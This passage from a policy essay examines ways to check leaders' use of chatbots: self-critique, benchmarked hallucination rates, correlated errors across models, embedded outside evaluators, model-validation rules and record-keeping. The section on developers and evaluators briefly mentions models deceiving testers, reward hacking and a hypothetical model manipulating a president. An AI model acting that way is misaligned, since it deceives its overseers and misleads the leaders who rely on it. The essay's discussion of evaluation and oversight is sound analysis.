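Participants would also need a reason to want a particular answer, as Churchill did when he wanted Wavell to attack. The researchers could ask them to announce a policy first and pay them a bonus if they never had to reverse it. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments to test how teams behave when an organisation's rules require them to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A general's staff work under such rules, and few of them decide alone.

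In a further condition, participants would see the model's answer and decide for themselves whether to call the analyst. This would come closest to how leaders use chatbots now. Lu and colleagues' third experiment gives some hope that people ask for help at useful moments, but its participants had no stake in whether a film review was positive. A leader with a policy to defend might call the analyst only when the model's answer was unwelcome.

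## Who could check a leader's use of a language model?

A leader who consults a chatbot alone has nobody to challenge its answer before making a decision, but there are other ways to get some of that scrutiny. The language model can criticise its own answer. The company that built the model, and the outside evaluators given access to it, know a great deal about its faults. Governments already employ specialists who check other kinds of model.

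### Asking the model to check itself

A language model can do much of an analyst's work if the leader asks. Within minutes it can list the assumptions behind an estimate of when hospital beds will run out, redo the calculation with different assumptions, and give the best argument that the beds will last longer.

The minister's office can also write a standing instruction that the chatbot receives with every question. It could tell the chatbot to ask about missing details before answering, to give a range, and to name the one observation that would change the answer most. This would probably help with wording the question, since the models in Su and Cardie's study were fairly good at spotting ambiguity once told to look for it.

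It would help less with the data, because a language model still lacks local knowledge that nobody has written down. Asking for objections to every answer can also make decisions worse by casting doubt on all of them. The leader needs to know which answers to doubt, so it matters how reliably a model flags gaps in its knowledge.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, includes a measure called the hallucination rate:

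hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to get right, and measures how often it answered them wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The leading models differ widely. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

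The 59% is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can use these figures to estimate how a model would do on 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
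|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max effort) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

The last column matters most to a leader deciding whether to believe an answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5, yet a smaller share of its answers is wrong, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer chances to hallucinate. Gemini 4 Argon is the safest of the four to believe, but it fails to give a full answer to about half the questions.

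An intermediary who says "I don't know" is useful if the leader can then call a specialist. If there is no specialist to call, the leader may put the question to a chatbot that guesses.

Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort, when it reasons more before answering, and 4% at medium effort. Someone using a chatbot on a phone may not know which effort setting is on.

The models have improved quickly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. Claude Fable 5.2 now gives more than six correct answers for every false one, on a version of the test from which the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

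The test measures what a model can recall, though, and a leader's chatbot can usually also search the web, which should fill some gaps. More importantly, every question in the test has a known answer, so it is good evidence about how a model handles facts but much weaker evidence about its forecasts. Nobody knew in advance how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture, and a model that declines to answer when it can't recall a point of law may still give far too narrow a range when forecasting an epidemic.

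### Asking several models

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI governance, suggests a further check in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), her reply to a Korean journalist's questions about leaders and chatbots. She wrote that she does not use generative AI much, but that when an answer isn't easy to get, she tries several independent models, "preferably from different countries and knowledgebases". She also asks several people from different academic backgrounds about a hard problem.

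One model may not be an independent check on another, because models learn from much of the same text and can find the same mistaken web page. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when different companies had built them.

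A hypothetical example shows how this misleads a leader. Three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right in about 90% of cases. All three are right in 51.2% of cases and wrong in 0.8%, so a unanimous answer is right more than 98% of the time.

If all three models rely on the same false report for one question in ten, but each still answers 80% of all questions correctly, the majority is still right about 87% of the time, which is better than asking one model. But all three are wrong together on about 10% of questions, and a unanimous answer is right only 86% of the time. A leader who treats unanimity as near-certainty, as people in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments tended to, will be much too confident.

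Disagreement between models is therefore more useful than agreement. If three models answer the same question differently, the leader learns with little effort that somebody should look at the evidence. The wording has to be identical, since different questions can produce conflicting answers even from a single chatbot, as they did for the Korean politicians.

Using models from different countries, as Bryson advises, makes shared errors less likely, but it is hard to do on the most sensitive subjects. She warns in the same interview that leaders dealing with national security must think about espionage. A president who asks an American, a French and a Chinese chatbot about a planned raid reveals the plan to three companies. The method suits less sensitive subjects, such as school meals, much better.

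A leader could also check the sources that a chatbot cites. Bryson points out that an answer may not have come from the source it cites, but a reader can still see whether the source supports the claim. She adds that somebody has to set aside resources for the checking. In a leader's office that means staff, which puts people back between the leader and the model.

Angjelin Hila argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2024) that language models reliably pass on information that other people have already justified, but cannot justify it themselves. People who accept correct results without understanding them may gradually lose the ability to do their jobs as professionals and citizens. Hila's account of rationality offers a way to think about how much checking is enough, because it requires a person either to understand why a claim is true or, failing that, to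 consistently evaluate how reliable its source is.

Leaders have never understood the reasons behind most of what their experts told them, so they have always depended heavily on judging their sources. They could judge a human adviser over years of meetings. A chatbot is harder to judge because it covers so many subjects and because the company can replace the model behind it at any time. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 50% and its successor's was 59%, in results published three weeks apart. A leader who had correctly learned how far to trust the first would have trusted the second slightly too much.

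Checks that rely on the model add almost no delay, and no official can use them to keep an answer from the leader. But the leader has to choose to make them each time, and a leader who wants to go ahead can skip the follow-up questions or stop at the first chatbot that agrees.

### Developers and outside evaluators

A developer can run thousands of tests on its model before release and usually publishes some of the results in a system card, a long document that describes what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and which safeguards the company added. A government can learn from a system card, for example, whether the model tends to flatter users or has deceived its testers, but not whether it can correctly explain how that government's health ministry counts cases.

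Developers are the producers on MacKenzie's curve, so they should have doubts to pass on, but they also sell the product. Outside evaluators are more like the meteorologists in Lahsen's study, who knew enough to test the climate models without having built them. In late 2026, two of the leading developers gave outside evaluators more access.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get employee-like access. The company explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team has six members, who work in the company's offices on its equipment.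 Anthropic can insist on removing some sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions.

METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

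This is uncertainty absorption again, but METR handled it much better than the Army handled its rates of advance. METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see what evidence is missing, and an official who needs more can ask Anthropic for it by name.

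OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, including METR, who will examine the alignment of the company's models (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring. Another assessor is Transluce, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", meaning earning a high score in training without doing the task properly.

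Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the company's new safety programme as apparently much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme falls short of the promise but thinks the assessors are well chosen and their projects valuable. Mowshowitz also notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

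A model that manipulates its users would be especially dangerous if a president used it. An analyst in a ministry would have little chance of detecting the manipulation from a few answers. Evaluators who can watch a model in training, or read the company's unpublished tests, have a much better chance.

Evaluators study the model's general behaviour and do not know what the leader asked. Even an entirely honest model can use a doubling time from the wrong country. Of the intermediary's six tasks, evaluators help mainly with stating limits, and only with limits that apply to every user.

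They also work at only some of the companies. Trump reportedly used Grok and Lee used Gemini, so even a perfect report from inside Anthropic or OpenAI would have contained nothing about the model either president was using.

Evaluators' financial interests are another difficulty. Anthropic believes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it practical experience of how organisations use the models but also a reason not to discourage its clients from using them. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation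 and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch, quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

For a government, the main drawback of relying on evaluators is that the developer decides who gets access and what they may publish. Delay is a smaller problem as long as the evaluation takes place before the leader needs an answer. But when a company releases new versions every couple of months, a six-week study may finish just as the version it examined goes out of use. A leader can also avoid an unfavourable report by switching to a model that nobody has evaluated.

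### Rules for checking official models

Specialists in government are better placed than evaluators to know what the leader is asking and where the data came from. Britain has the most developed rules for these specialists, which it adopted after an expensive mistake.

In October 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled its decision to award the West Coast rail franchise to FirstGroup. Officials had miscalculated how much money bidders had to set aside in case the business went badly. They had mishandled inflation and used a spreadsheet tool designed for another purpose. The Treasury's most senior official, Nicholas Macpherson, then reviewed how the whole government checked its models. His 2013 review counted about 500 "business-critical" models and recommended that each have a named senior owner, who would confirm that the model was fit for purpose before anyone used it.

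The first edition of the Aqua Book, published in 2015, turned these ideas into guidance. The 2025 edition keeps the principle that checking should be proportionate, so a model used for a billion-pound decision gets far more scrutiny than one used for a routine estimate.

There is little evidence that the British rules work. In 2022 the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, found that departments had made progress since Macpherson's review but still had weaknesses, including in how they dealt with uncertainty. Auditors can check whether a department has a list of models and a signature for each one, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the rules led ministers to make better decisions, because they would need to compare those decisions with similar ones made without the rules.

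American banks have had stricter requirements. In joint guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked banks to have models validated by people who neither built nor used them. The regulators called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the competence to find a model's faults, the incentive to report them and enough influence to get them fixed. Validators were to examine the theory behind a model and compare its predictions with what happened.

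The guidance also required banks to validate models bought from suppliers who kept the details secret, relying more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models. A government that uses a commercial language model also depends on a supplier that keeps the details secret.

Within a year, validation failed at JPMorgan Chase. A trading unit that kept exceeding its risk limit introduced a new model of how much it might lose on a bad day. The bank's reviewers, under pressure to be quick, approved it in January 2012, and the unit's estimated risk fell by about half. Investigators later found, among other problems, a spreadsheet that divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4% to 6%, the two-point change is 40% of the average but 20% of the sum, so the error halved the measured change. The unit lost about $6 billion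 that year.

The reviewers had the competence to find this problem and the authority to stop the model, but the people who wanted the lower number decided how quickly the review went. Managers at Silicon Valley Bank also got round an unwelcome model. In 2022, when the model showed too much risk from rising interest rates, they changed its assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money at the bank, which made the risk look smaller. The bank failed in March 2023.

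These failures show that a rule requiring a second person is not enough if that person has no time to check the model. Validation may still work more often than the failures suggest, because a faulty model that a validator stops never becomes a scandal.

A different approach is to let outsiders test the model, as happened with energy models. After the oil crisis of 1973, American politicians argued over forecasts from large computer models that few people outside the modelling teams understood. In the late 1970s, a group at MIT began assessing other people's models and distinguished several depths of assessment. Assessors could read the modellers' documents, ask the modellers to do particular runs, or run the model themselves. The deeper assessments were slow and expensive, but they could find faults that the modellers had not documented.

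Since 1976, Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum has asked several teams to run the same scenarios through their own models and has then worked out why the results differ. The US Energy Information Administration publishes comparisons of its old projections with what later happened, which gives anyone who uses its next projection a record of past errors. No leader has an equivalent record for a chatbot's answers on policy.

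### Testing a model with no stated range

All these rules assume that a model has a purpose, so a reviewer can ask whether the model is fit for that purpose. Anyone who knew what the rail tool was for could see that it was being misused, but no question is obviously outside a chatbot's purpose.

Specialists would therefore have to approve particular uses of a model instead of the model itself. They could list the kinds of question that a leader's office often asks, such as what a law requires, what a weapon costs or how fast an epidemic will grow. For each kind, they would collect past cases with known outcomes, put them to the model with the same standing instruction that the leader's office uses, and score the answers. They would then write a short sheet listing what the model may answer alone, what needs an analyst and what it should not answer at all, which would give the chatbot the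 stated range it lacks.

A model that is wrong 5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of answering 60 questions in a row correctly. Specialists who saw 60 correct answers out of 60 could therefore conclude only that the error rate is probably below 5%. To test 20 kinds of question this way, they would need 1,200 cases. A language model can answer them in an afternoon, but people may need months to assemble them and agree on the right answers.

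The specialists would also have to avoid cases covered in the model's training data, because a model that "predicts" a 2024 election correctly may only be repeating that data. They could use events from after the model's training ended or change the details of older ones. Either way, the cases go out of date as companies release newer models. The office would also have to repeat the tests with each release, because an upgrade can make a model guess more often.

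Checking a leader's use of a language model is in one respect easier than the MIT group's task, because the group had to learn another team's program before they could run it. Anyone can run a chatbot, and can run it a thousand times with small changes in wording. But the specialists cannot read its assumptions the way a modeller could read the breakpoints in a war game, so they would know how often it had been wrong on similar questions without knowing why.

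An office will never have enough cases to test the model on rare decisions. It cannot assemble 60 captures of a foreign president, for example. It could test the model on parts of the problem, such as how armies behaved after other leaders fell, but an analyst who knows the country would still have to judge how well those cases apply.

That analyst must also go back to the evidence. When the commanders in the Middle East received the report on the Chinese ship, the useful check was to look at the underlying intelligence. Asking the chatbot again would have added nothing, and an assurer who does only that approves the answer without checking it.

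A leader may not have time for a review. In the invented country, the emergency ward takes 18 days to open and the beds could fill in as few as 16, so a three-day review before any decision could leave patients without beds for five days. The leader could order the ward at once, have the specialists check the estimate while the builders work, and cancel the order if they find that the beds will last. That works when an action is easy to reverse. Boarding a foreign ship is hard to reverse, so a review that takes a few hours would usually be worth the delay. A sensible rule would therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo.

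Gatekeeping is a greater danger here than with the other checks. A unit that has to approve every answer can keep the ones it dislikes from the leader, and officers complained that McNamara's small staff had similar control over his decisions. The unit could instead be allowed to attach an objection but not to withhold the answer, so that the leader would see both.

A leader who finds even this check irritating can easily avoid it, since nobody has to approve a question that a president types into a phone. A leader can also close the unit, as Hegseth did with the Office of Net Assessment, or leave it with too few staff, as GAO found had happened in weapons testing. The best protection is for the specialists to be useful, because an office that gives a better answer within the hour will get more of the leader's questions than one that only finds fault.

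### Keeping the questions and answers

If nobody can check an answer beforehand, an accurate record at least lets someone check it later. The record would need to include the exact question, the full answer, the date, the model version and any documents the model used. Two House Democrats asked Trump to preserve his exchanges for this kind of review.

A reviewer with a record of the leader's questions and the model's answers could see what a question had left out, and could reword it to test whether the answer depended on the wording. With enough records, the leader's staff could also measure the model's calibration. If the model has given 40 ranges with 90% confidence and only 24 contain the true figure, instead of about 36, the staff should widen the next one. This works only if someone records the outcomes, which governments seldom do even for their human advisers.

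Records can help outsiders check a leader who is still in office. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Journalists could read the answers and judge how much he had relied on them.

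The American rules work more slowly. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the records of a president's official work belong to the public, but people generally cannot request them until five years after the president leaves office. The law also requires officials who use a private messaging account for official business to copy the message to an official account within 20 days. Congress had messages between people in mind, and it is unclear how the rule would apply if a president asked a chatbot a question through a visitor's account.

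Even if the text is saved, a reviewer may be unable to reproduce what the leader saw, because companies withdraw old versions of a model and even the same version can answer differently the next day. Bryson still thinks leaders and experts should set an example by showing how they used AI. In a recent talk, she put an AI-generated image on a slide with the prompt and the name of the system that made it. She did not think it mattered much whether anyone could reproduce the image exactly.

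Record-keeping causes almost no delay and gives nobody the power to block an answer, but it can discourage leaders from asking questions openly. A minister who expects to read a naive question in a newspaper may not ask it, or may ask it on a private phone. A foreign spy who obtained a complete file of a president's questions would also learn what the president was worried about and planning. A government could reduce both problems by keeping the file secret for some years and letting only a few auditors read it during that time. Bryson doubts that there is any simple way to monitor whether leaders use AI well. She puts more weight on surrounding powerful people with others who can hold them to account. Those people would need to know that a leader had consulted the chatbot before they could ask to see the file.
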